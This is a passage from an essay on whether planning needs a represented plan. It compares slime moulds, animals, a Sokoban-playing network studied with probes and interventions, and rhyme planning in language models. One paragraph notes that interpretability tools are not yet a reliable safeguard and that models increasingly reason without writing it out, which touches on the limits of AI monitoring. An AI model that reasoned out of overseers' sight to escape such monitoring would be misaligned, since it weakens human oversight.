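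- *Each group prefers the arm for the food it is full of.* A recent meal probably strengthens the response to whatever cue went with it. That would be an interesting kind of memory, but not evidence of a goal.
- *Neither group goes anywhere.* The pieces are too full to forage, and the experimenter should try smaller meals.

The second result would still need a check, because a plasmodium takes up food A while touching arm 1, and its reaction to that arm might come to depend directly on how much A is in its fluid. Heyes and Dickinson's other criterion suggests a test. For some of the trained plasmodia, the experimenter would still put food A in arm 1 whenever they entered, but would supply it just as often when they stayed out. The arm and the food would still go together, but entering would no longer affect whether food came. A plasmodium that had only linked the two should keep its preference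 for arm 1, whereas one that entered in order to get the food should lose that preference.

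## Artificial networks examined for an internal plan

Kabadayi and Osvath could see only what their ravens chose, but a researcher studying an artificial neural network can record every number inside it, change some of them and rerun it from the same starting point. Several groups have used these methods to look for plans in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, and others have looked for plans in language models.

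### A puzzle with moves that cannot be undone

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and 8 × 8 squares inside the walls. Sokoban seems to call for planning because a person would look several pushes ahead before moving a box.

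In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban using only rewards. They gave it no model of the rules and no procedure for searching through moves. The network has three layers, each with its own set of numbers for every square of the board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move and carries the results over to the next move.

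Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly few examples, and do better with more time to compute. The network solved 99% of new levels of the basic kind, and its success rate dropped by only 3.5% when they added boxes, up to seven. When they trained it on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, compared with 33.5% for a smaller version. They also held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. This raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but a simpler network did not improve.

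So the network plans in the behavioural sense. But some of these signs of planning also appear in organisms that seem to have no internal representations of their options. Slime moulds can navigate mazes that are new to them, and *Dictyostelium* cells made better choices at a junction after the attractant had had time to drain from the dead end.

### Reading future moves with a probe

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of the same design using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activity. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a square, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square. Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never.

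The probe predicts the answer for a square from only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. For each of the five possible answers, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. With 160 weights, it is too simple to compute much by itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000, using what the player went on to do as the correct answers.

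A simple probe might predict an obvious push from the layout of the board alone. Bush and colleagues therefore trained control probes on the board instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse than the probes trained on activity. Adding the eight surrounding squares to each probe's input helped the controls a lot but hardly helped the others. The network therefore seems to hold the information about each square's future at that square.

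The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the arrows first follow a short route that turns out to be blocked, then switch to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the predictions kept improving over the 15 extra passes through the network. This probably explains why extra computing steps helped in the 2019 experiments.

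Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, that a similar probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduced its reward. The circles came mostly at the start of a level, when the plan was poor, and the plan improved faster during them than at other times. Giving the network six extra computing steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Training had apparently favoured walking in circles because it gave the network time to compute before a push it could not undo.

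### Information a network holds but may not use

A successful probe shows that a network's activity contains some information, but not that the network uses that information to choose moves. Researchers test this by changing the activity and checking whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or long route. The player normally took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the player solved the level by the long route.

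This worked in 90% to 99% of the levels with two walking routes and 56% to 81% of those with two pushing routes, depending on the layer they changed. Adding random numbers of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the pushing levels. The random results varied widely, so some arbitrary disturbances also sent the player the long way round. Without this comparison, the effect of the probes' weights would have looked larger than it was.

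Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose. If *h* is the list of numbers at a square and *p* the probe's weights for one answer, the probe's total for that answer is h·p, which means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up. The smallest change that raises this total to a chosen level α is

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / (p·p)

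For example, if h is (1, 2) and p is (3, 4), the total is 11. Adding 19/25 of p to h gives (3.28, 5.04), which raises the total to 30. The researchers also set the totals for the other directions to zero.

The table shows how well each probe predicted the future and how often changing the activity changed the player's action as intended. The F1 score, here out of 100, combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The "best case" column counts a success if the researchers could produce at least one alternative direction without an obvious dead end.

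| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will receive a box next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the player's direction, but changing the network's activity along the next-box probe's weights hardly ever changed the action. The network may choose its pushes without using information about the next box in the form the probe reads.

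A failed intervention is weak evidence, though. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activity at only one square, so the numbers at other squares still fitted the old plan. The strength of the change, α, matters too. A small α may have no effect, while a large one can make the player act at random, so the researchers searched for the value that worked best.

### A plan that spreads across the board

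*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the plan can be read without probes, directly from individual parts of the network. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The paper calls 59 of the 96 channels *path channels*. In these, a high number at a square means the player will leave that square, or push a box off it, in a particular direction. Eight other channels mostly mark where the targets, boxes and player are.

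When the researchers erased what the path channels carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

Directly changing the box channels redirected the player in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the 2024 probe. For the player's own movement, the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The player channels affect the move only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was. This may also explain why Bush and colleagues had so much success with walking routes, since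 in those levels the player was on its way to the boxes.

Because the plan sits in identifiable channels, the researchers could follow how the network builds it:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend these marks into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A path continues straight where it can and turns where it cannot.
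3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that runs into them and erase it, so that another path can replace it.
4. Where paths in different directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the others.

In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were active in the network at first. The slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for the two directions, both routes stayed active. The 2024 study had found no sign that the network held several plans at once or chose between them, and had tentatively concluded that it did not search in this way. This result is good evidence that it does, at least for some choices.

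The network compares the routes only crudely. Each step reduces the reward, but the numbers on a path do not fall as the path gets longer. The network usually picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. Suppose a path grows by one square at each end in every round of computation. A route of six squares is complete after three rounds and one of ten after five, by which time the shorter one may have suppressed it. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the player take the longer of two routes.

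This looks rather like a slime mould in a maze. The paths spread mostly from each square to its neighbours, although the network also passes a summary of the whole board to every square. Dead ends fade, and a small advantage grows until one route is left. But the slime mould's tubes are the routes themselves, whereas the numbers in a path channel represent pushes that have not happened yet and may never happen. Changing these numbers while the board stays the same changes the pushes that follow.

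No experiment on *Physarum* has found an inner state of this kind. However, nobody can record everything inside a plasmodium or change one part of its state at will, as researchers can with an artificial network.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break. To finish a rhyming couplet, it could write the second line without regard to the rhyme and choose a rhyming word only at the end, or it could choose the rhyming word first and write a line that leads up to it.

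In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for an internal plan. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how it produced the second line, the researchers built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million *features*. These are units that become active for something a person can often recognise, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound.

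Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The researchers had expected the model to find the rhyme only at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", several words before the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

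Lindsey and colleagues then forced features for "rabbit" or "green" to be active in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. A line about moonlight, for example, became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One listed success ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so either they counted near misses or the features represent the animal as well as the word. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because the model does not always plan or because their features do not capture every plan.

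### How general is rhyme planning?

The evidence from other models is mixed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. Gemma answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the analysis found no sign of a plan, and suppressing the features for "habit" did not change the words that came before it. The paper suggests that the model improvises, and that cues from sound and topic combine late in the line.

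Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, came to the opposite conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They averaged a model's activity over lines that end in one rhyme, such as "pain", and subtracted the average for another, such as "sick". When they added one and a half times this difference to the model's activity at the end of a line ending in "brick", the model rhymed with "pain" instead.

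A change in the final word alone would not show planning, because the activity at the last word of a line has to carry that word's sound, and a model could simply look it up when it needs a rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore checked whether the rest of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, leaving text such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and let the model complete it. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and changing the target rhyme also changed the words before it. They also found that when a model answered questions, pushing it towards "heart" instead of "eye" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often.

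This is good evidence that the coming rhyme affects the words before it, but it does not show that the models choose a particular word at the line break. Changing activity at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two components carried most of the information about the rhyme forward, and they usually made a difference only towards the end of the line.

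Signs of planning seem to increase with model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activity at the line break and at the first token of the new line. In the Gemma-3 family, the line-break probe was more accurate than the first-token probe by 0.11 in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and by 0.38 in the largest, with 27 billion. These probe results show that more information is present at the line break, but not that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) likewise found that larger Qwen-3 models planned more successfully in other tasks, but they used little planning for couplets.

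The most thorough attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result in small models is *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which found no rhyme plan at the line break in 8,640 generated lines. Changing the activity at the line break almost completely determined the next token, but the effect disappeared before the end of the line. The paper leaves three explanations open: the models may be too small (it estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger), they may have plans that the method cannot detect, or they may choose the rhyme only when they get to it.

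The same paper raises a problem for one of Anthropic's arguments. Lindsey and colleagues had found that changing the "rabbit" features affected the rhyme only at the line break, which suggested that the plan was stored there. In the small models, changes also worked best at a single position, but that position was the same whatever the researchers added. An effect confined to one place may show where a model is easiest to influence rather than where a plan is stored. This explanation is harder to apply to the changes that Lindsey and colleagues saw in the wording of the whole line.

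### The limits of looking inside

The Sokoban network is tiny by current standards, with 1.29 million parameters, yet Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They used the method to analyse a substitute that only partly reproduces the original model, so they checked their conclusions by intervening in the original.

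An intervention can show that a state affects what a network does, but not that the network would reach that state by itself, especially if the intervention was strong, or that the researchers labelled the state correctly. Nor does it show whether the network compared the planned action with any alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues had to trace the connections between channels to answer that question for Sokoban, and nobody has done the same for a large language model's plans.

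That may remain so for some time. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully describing the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

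Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard against bad behaviour. Reading what models write is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

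## Whether planning requires a represented plan

A slime mould also finds good routes, but no experiment has found a plan in one like the Sokoban network's. The table compares the main cases. Entries with an asterisk follow from the proposed mechanisms, but no experiment described so far has tested them.

| Case | Where the information lies | Does the system compare options before acting? | What happens when the goal or the conditions change |
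|---|---|---|---|
| Slime mould that fills a maze | In the layout of the maze, the places with food and the widths of the tubes | No. Fluid flows along all the routes at once | If the food moves, the flow changes and the tubes remodel over hours* |
| Slime mould on the travelling-salesman chip | Distances in the computer, the current combination of cities in the cell's branches | No. Neither the cell nor the computer compares complete tours | A new map needs new penalties in the computer |
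| Droplet that follows acid | In the acid gradient | No | The droplet follows the old gradient until a new one forms* |
| *Dictyostelium* cells in a maze | In the attractant, which the cells use up | Each cell compares only its front with its rear | Some cells turn back when the supply from another branch takes over |
| Slime mould in a U-shaped trap | In the glucose gradient and the slime trail | No | The trail still repels the plasmodium if the food moves* |
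| Slime mould after regular cold spells | In rhythms inside the cell, if the oscillator model is right | No | The slowing fades after a few missed spells |
| Rat after moderate training | In the rat's memory of the food and its value | Not shown | The rat presses less as soon as it dislikes the food |
| Rat after long training | In a habit that the lever triggers | No | The rat keeps pressing |
| Raven that chooses a tool | In the raven, as an expected event or as a learned value | Disputed | Nobody has spoiled the reward |
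| Sokoban network | In the path channels | Yes, for at least some choices | Changing the plan inside the network redirects the player |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku finishing a couplet | In features for the rhyming word | Not shown | Forcing a new rhyming word often changes the whole line |

### An argument from simple systems

The simpler cases in the table suggest a general argument:

1. Some of these systems plan.
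2. Nothing in those systems stands for the goal or for the route to it.
3. So planning does not require a represented plan.

One example of a system that plans without representing a plan would show that planning does not require one, but only if "plan" means the same thing throughout the argument. In the behavioural sense, the conclusion follows and is not very surprising, since it means that something can reliably find good routes without representing them, as the droplet does. In the representational sense, the premises that the system plans and that it represents no plan contradict each other, because a system that plans in that sense must have stand-ins for its options.

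The argument can therefore show that certain tasks don't require representational planning, but not that such planning works without representations. People might once have taken a solved maze as a sign that the solver represented the route, but the droplets rule out that inference. It is harder to say how many other tasks can also be solved without a represented plan.

### Control without a model

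The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that a great many actions that look planned are produced without a represented plan. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he described robots with no map and no central program to choose their actions. One layer of control kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The layers ran at the same time, and the higher ones could override the lower ones.

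Brooks objected to maps for practical reasons. A map takes work to build and becomes inaccurate when someone moves a chair, while a robot that keeps checking the room has current information. *Enactive Pragmatism and Ecological Psychology* quotes his remark that the world is "its own best model" and notes that biologists have linked *Physarum*'s behaviour to his robots. The filled maze is an extreme example of his idea, since the plasmodium touches every passage and does not need to remember any of them.

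Tim van Gelder's *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995) describes the governor on a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. An engineer could instead build a device that measures the speed, compares it with a target and calculates how far to move the valve. The governor controls the speed without any of these steps, and van Gelder suggested that cognition might work similarly.

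Tim van Gelder denied that the angle of a centrifugal governor's arms represents the engine's speed, because the angle and the speed continuously affect each other. William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, and that this is why the valve moves as it should. Even if Bechtel is right, no separate part represents the target speed, which results from the weights, arms and linkage together, so the governor's goal is implicit. But the governor only holds one quantity steady, which isn't much like planning, so it supports the argument less than solving a maze does.

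In *What are plans for?* (1990), Philip Agre and David Chapman objected to the idea that a plan is a program that a person carries out. They compared plans to directions one person gives another. Someone told to "turn left at the church" still has to recognise the church and get round any roadworks. Agre and Chapman had written a program that played a video game without planning, by responding to whatever mattered at that moment. They thought that a lot of orderly behaviour needs no plan, but that people do use plans, along with several other things, to decide what to do next.

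Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea explain goal-directedness by a larger field that surrounds a system and guides it, as a chemical gradient guides a bacterium. If the bacterium strays, the gradient still guides it back. Their account explains how a system can recover from disturbances without storing its goal, and it fits the droplet well.

It fits other cases less well. In the filled maze, the guiding field is the pressure in the plasmodium's own fluid, so it is external only to each stretch of tube wall. In the U-shaped trap, the glucose field leads the plasmodium into the dead end, and the plasmodium gets out with the help of slime it produced. A rat pressing a lever in a devaluation test has no field of food around it.

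### Does a physical explanation rule out planning?

Solé and Pla-Mauri reject the claim that the slime mould plans. They attribute the collapse of a closed loop of tubes to local feedback and physical constraints "rather than higher-order planning", although they grant that it looks like a sophisticated response to poor surroundings. More generally, they argue that the organism's apparent intelligence emerges in an artificial setting, once experimenters have specified the problem, and is not a cognitive faculty.

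Their best reason is that many non-living things also find efficient paths. They mention water, droplets, chemical waves, and marbles that roll on a tilted surface and settle into patterns like those of efficient transport networks. If finding such patterns were enough for planning, the marbles would be planning too, and most people would rather stop saying that slime moulds plan than accept that.

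Someone who uses "planning" in the behavioural sense can accept this comparison, because that sense does not specify a mechanism. The disagreement is then only about the word. In the representational sense, a physical explanation counts against a represented plan only if it accounts for the behaviour without any state that represents future actions. In the Sokoban network, for example, every number follows from simple arithmetic, yet some of those numbers represent future pushes.

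For the filled maze, the models of flow and tube width seem to do that, but they cover much less of what a slime mould does in a forest. Solé and Pla-Mauri write that its advancing fronts detect gradients and let it "compare multiple potential routes simultaneously", but their equations do not describe those fronts.

### Early losses and later gains

The philosopher Daniel Little has a different reason for denying that slime moulds plan. In a blog post about the Tokyo experiment, Understanding Society's *Slime mold intelligence*, he describes the organism's method as trial and error combined with local feedback. Branches extend at random, and each one then grows or shrinks according to its own results. He calls this process myopic and compares it to natural selection. (Little also mistakes *Physarum* for a colony of independent cells, but his argument does not depend on this.)

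Little draws two conclusions. One is that slime moulds should find networks that are better than any slight variation on them but not necessarily the best overall. Whether this is true depends on how the tubes widen in response to flow. Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma proved that the network always reaches the shortest path when widening is proportional to flow. If widening rises more steeply with flow, the network can get stuck on a longer path, as Little expects. He allows that a slime mould could avoid this by exploring all the possibilities, as it does when it fills a maze.

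He also concludes that a myopic process can't make early sacrifices to gain more later. He writes that slime moulds "would not be very good at chess, Go, or war."

The U-shaped trap is a good test of this, because a plasmodium at the closed end has to move away from the food before reaching it. Nearly all the plasmodia on clean agar did so. The slime-avoiding traveller on the grid also takes an early loss before a later gain, although its rule uses only the neighbouring squares. Little's conclusion is therefore wrong as a claim about behaviour.

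But the gain does not help cause the loss. Suppose the barrier ran right across the dish, leaving no way round. The traveller would still back away from the closed end, because it cannot reach the ground behind the food-side wall and the nearest squares have slime on them. A person with a map would see that retreating was pointless.

A chess player gives up a queen because of a position that will arise several moves later. That position does not exist yet, so it can affect the choice only if something in the player represents it, or if similar sacrifices have worked before. Lind's simulated ravens fit the second case, since they passed up a small piece of food for a token because earlier trials had given the token a high value. Little's claim holds in a narrower form: a process that responds only to present conditions and traces of the past can't choose a new kind of sacrifice because of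 its future results.

### Cognition without a brain

Other biologists dispute the premise that nothing in a slime mould stands for a goal. In the *Guardian* on 8 September 2026, Samanth Subramanian reported on the wider argument about intelligence. According to Improbable Research, his article mainly profiles Toshiyuki Nakagaki, who ran the maze and Tokyo experiments, and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University.

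Nakagaki suggests that *Physarum* may have improved on Tokyo's railways because it is free of human bias and politics. The published scores don't support this, since the slime moulds' networks broke apart more easily than the railways. The organisers of the Ig Nobel Prizes, which reward research that is both funny and thought-provoking, did not take a side. They gave the maze experiment a prize for cognitive science and the Tokyo experiment one for transportation planning.

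Levin belongs to a research programme called *basal cognition*, which looks for the basic processes that let organisms track their surroundings and respond appropriately before nervous systems evolved. Its main premise, as Reid explains it, is that complex cognition must have evolved from something simpler. Organisms without brains live in a changing and dangerous world, so they too would benefit from detecting, storing and using information.

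Some of its supporters start from a broad definition of cognition. *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo* describes Pamela Lyon's "biogenic" approach, in which cognition includes registering information, remembering important experiences and acting purposefully to survive, all of which a single cell can do. Baluška and Levin (2016), in *On Having No Head*, define cognition as everything involved in acquiring, storing, processing and using information, at any level of organisation.

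On these definitions *Physarum* clearly has cognition, but it need not represent a goal or the route through a maze. Baluška and Levin write that they "do not claim anything like higher-order symbolic representations". They reproduce a scale that runs from simple reflexes to systems that model themselves and their surroundings to work out what would happen under other conditions. An organism's place on the scale depends on which kind of description best helps people predict and control it.

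The evolutionary argument gives a reason to treat a slime mould differently from a droplet. Baluška and Levin point out that ion channels, electrical connections between cells and neurotransmitters are all older than brains, and in their view neurons made these mechanisms faster. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, describe the search for such shared mechanisms as a central aim of the field, and report that some critics find it preposterous to study cognition in bacteria. A droplet has no ancestry in common with animals, so it can't share mechanisms with them through common descent. However, a shared mechanism can have different functions in different places, as in heart muscle, which also depends on ion channels but does not represent goals.

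### A worm that regrows two heads

Levin's work on flatworms is better evidence that a body can store a goal outside the brain. In the IAI TV interview *Michael Levin*, he says his group is looking for ways to communicate "anatomical goals" to groups of cells, so that they build whatever structure the researchers want.

McCormick's *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Tufts briefly disrupted the electrical signals between the cells of flatworms that were about to regrow a tail. The worms grew a second head instead, with eyes and a brain. When the researchers cut off both heads and put the rest of the body in plain water, the worms grew two heads again, and they did the same when the procedure was repeated. The researchers had not changed the worms' genes.

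This resembles turning the dial on a thermostat. A brief intervention changed the outcome the tissue works towards, and the change outlasted the intervention. If some electrical pattern in the tissue stands for the number of heads, and the cells use it to determine what to build, the worm explicitly represents a goal.

Two stable outcomes are not enough to show that there is a dial, because a simpler system could also produce them. If a bowl has two hollows in the bottom, a push can send a ball from one to the other, where it will stay and return after small disturbances, even though no part of the ball or the bowl stands for either hollow. The evidence for a dial would be stronger if researchers could set the pattern to many different body shapes and read the setting before the worm began to regrow.

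Even then, the result would be about flatworms, and nobody has changed a plasmodium's internal state and found that it then headed for a different kind of food.

### What a representation has to do

The disagreement also depends on how strict one is about what counts as a representation. William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), asks anyone who calls an inner state a representation to explain what it does that makes it one. He gives the firing pin of a gun as an example of something that does not qualify. The pin moves whenever someone pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge. Saying that the pin represents the trigger's position to the cartridge adds nothing to this causal explanation.

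A road map passes Ramsey's test. Drivers get to the right town because the lines on the map match the roads, so an explanation of their success would be incomplete without the match. Without some such test, almost anything could count as a representation. Mathematical functions can describe how a stomach changes during digestion, but the stomach doesn't represent those functions.

The thick tubes around an old meal probably fail the test. Cheng writes that the slime mould uses its body as a memory device, and the tubes do preserve an effect of the meal. But they influence the next response because wide tubes carry the softening substance quickly. Width and flow can fully explain this influence without assuming that the tubes stand for food.

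The slime trail is a harder case. Avoiding slime helps a plasmodium because slime usually marks ground that a slime mould has already searched. On agar coated with slime, where slime no longer marked any particular path, most plasmodia failed to reach the food. So the match between the slime and the searched ground helps explain why avoiding slime is useful, much as the match between the map and the roads helps explain why the map is useful.

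Even if the trail is a representation, it represents where a slime mould has been, not the food or the way out. The argument's second premise concerns only the goal and the route, so this does not affect the argument.

John Haugeland's definition of representation, summarised in Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, gives a similar result. On this definition, a system represents something if it coordinates its behaviour with a thing that is not reliably present, it uses a stand-in to do so, and the stand-in is part of a general scheme. The path channels in the Sokoban network meet all three conditions, because the pushes have not happened yet, numbers in the channels stand in for them, and the same scheme covers every square and direction.

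The rhythm in a plasmodium after cold spells comes closer to being a representation than the trail does. The next cold spell is still absent, and pulses at different intervals leave different rhythms, which might count as a very simple scheme. But in the oscillator model the cell does not consult the rhythm, so it is doubtful that the rhythm is a stand-in. Facchin also notes that the definition is circular, because it explains "representation" partly by referring to a *representational* scheme.

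### Targets that are absent or abstract

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, in *Doing without representing?* (1994), accepted that robots like Brooks's could manage without representations. Their objection was that such robots faced only problems in which something in the surroundings could guide them from moment to moment. They called other problems "representation-hungry", and Facchin explains the two types:

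- An *absent* target sends no signal that could guide the behaviour now. Someone who buys coffee beans today for tomorrow's breakfast is acting on an absent target.
- An *abstract* target does send signals, but they have too little in common. The pope's belongings include a ring and a robe, and no shared look or smell marks them as his.

Clark and Toribio's example from nature is a group of macaques. Monkeys that groom a high-ranking female tend to get her support in fights. Others avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped. Nothing they can see at that moment explains this, so it seems they must remember the grooming and know the female's rank.

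Most of the slime mould's tasks are not representation-hungry, because the scent of food, the pressure of fluid and the feel of slime all reach the plasmodium while it is moving. This helps to explain why a single cell can do so well at them, and it limits what the cell's success can show about tasks like planning a holiday.

Even so, a system can sometimes deal with an absent target without representing it. A plasmodium's oscillators could slow it when a cold spell was due, even though none came, and Lind's simulated learner chose the right tool while the apparatus was out of sight. In both cases past experience had changed how the system responded, so it didn't need to represent the absent thing. A moderately trained rat can immediately adjust to a change in the absent thing, but neither of these systems could.

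Facchin stresses that Clark and Toribio posed an empirical challenge, which was that nobody had yet explained representation-hungry tasks without appealing to representations. They did not argue that such tasks are impossible without them. Facchin, who opposes representations himself, thinks the challenge rests on the false assumption that the information needed for these tasks is generally missing from the surroundings. A shopper, for instance, can read a list and follow the signs over the aisles.

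Facchin may be right in general, but experimenters can remove the information on purpose, as they did in the raven experiments and the devaluation tests. A theory that does without representations most needs to explain these cases.

In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin (2014) doubt that tasks involving absent or abstract targets can settle whether cognition requires representations. In their view, whether these tasks require representations depends on whether more basic forms of cognition do. Remembering an object probably involves representations if perceiving it nearby already does, but memory might work without them if perception does.

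### A theorem about general agents

A mathematical argument starts from how many goals a system can pursue. An early attempt was the "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. Such a regulator might respond to every state with the same action, which would hardly make it a model.

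Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. By a *world model* they mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. They show that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can work out these probabilities. They assume that:

- the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other
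- the probabilities do not change over time
- the agent can observe the complete state of the world and has at least two possible actions
- the agent takes a goal as an input, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history
- the agent is reasonably good at all goals up to a certain *depth*, the number of subgoals that it has to achieve in order.

A cleaning robot's goal of going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher has a depth of two. A goal can also allow a choice between sequences, and the proof relies on such choices.

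Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to find this number by watching an agent. The observer sets a goal with two options. The agent can press a green button and succeed if the door opens *at most r* times in ten pulls, or press a red button and succeed if it opens *more than r* times. The agent's first move shows which option it has chosen.

A perfect agent presses red when r is 6, because the chance of at most six openings is 35%, and green when r is 7, because the chance of at most seven is 62%. An observer who sees only that the agent switches at 7 can calculate that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pulls, the agent switches at 70, which narrows the range to about 69.4% to 70.4%.

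Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. If P is the true probability and P̂ the observer's estimate, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest depth of goal that the agent can handle and δ (the Greek letter delta) measures how far it falls short of perfection. With a δ of 0.1, the agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible chance. For the lever, where P is 0.7, such an agent with a depth of 51 gives an error of at most about 0.1. A depth of 5,001 reduces this to 0.01.

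The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pulls, the error at a depth of 51 could be nearly 0.007, about seven times the true probability. An agent can therefore do well on most goals without having learned about events that hardly ever happen.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents completely failed at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

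### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem does not apply to *myopic* agents, which only have to achieve goals immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of even a perfect myopic agent gives no useful information about the size of any probability.

Suppose three levers open a door with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 60%. An agent that wants the door open at the next step pulls the third lever. It would do the same if the probabilities were 1%, 2% and 3%. Its choice depends only on which lever is best, so a fixed preference for the third is enough. Deeper goals require more than this preference, because the agent has to weigh up how often an action will succeed over many attempts.

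This fits Little's description of the slime mould, but even if *Physarum* could look further ahead, the original theorem would not apply to it, because a plasmodium senses only its immediate surroundings and its behaviour varies from one trial to the next. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole world and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the chance of success must be more than half the best possible, and the estimates are less accurate. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

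The theorem is hard to apply to slime moulds mainly because it requires an agent that accepts different goals. An experimenter cannot set a plasmodium the goal of visiting the oats, then the salt, then the oats again. It moves towards food and away from light regardless. A system that always pursues the same few outcomes can rely on rules that suit those outcomes, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain a model of the world.

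### A model without a place of its own

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that no agent can become general without learning a model of its world. They state that the theorem proves that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They present the theorem as an answer to Brooks, but he objected to building explicit representations, and the theorem does not show that a general agent has any.

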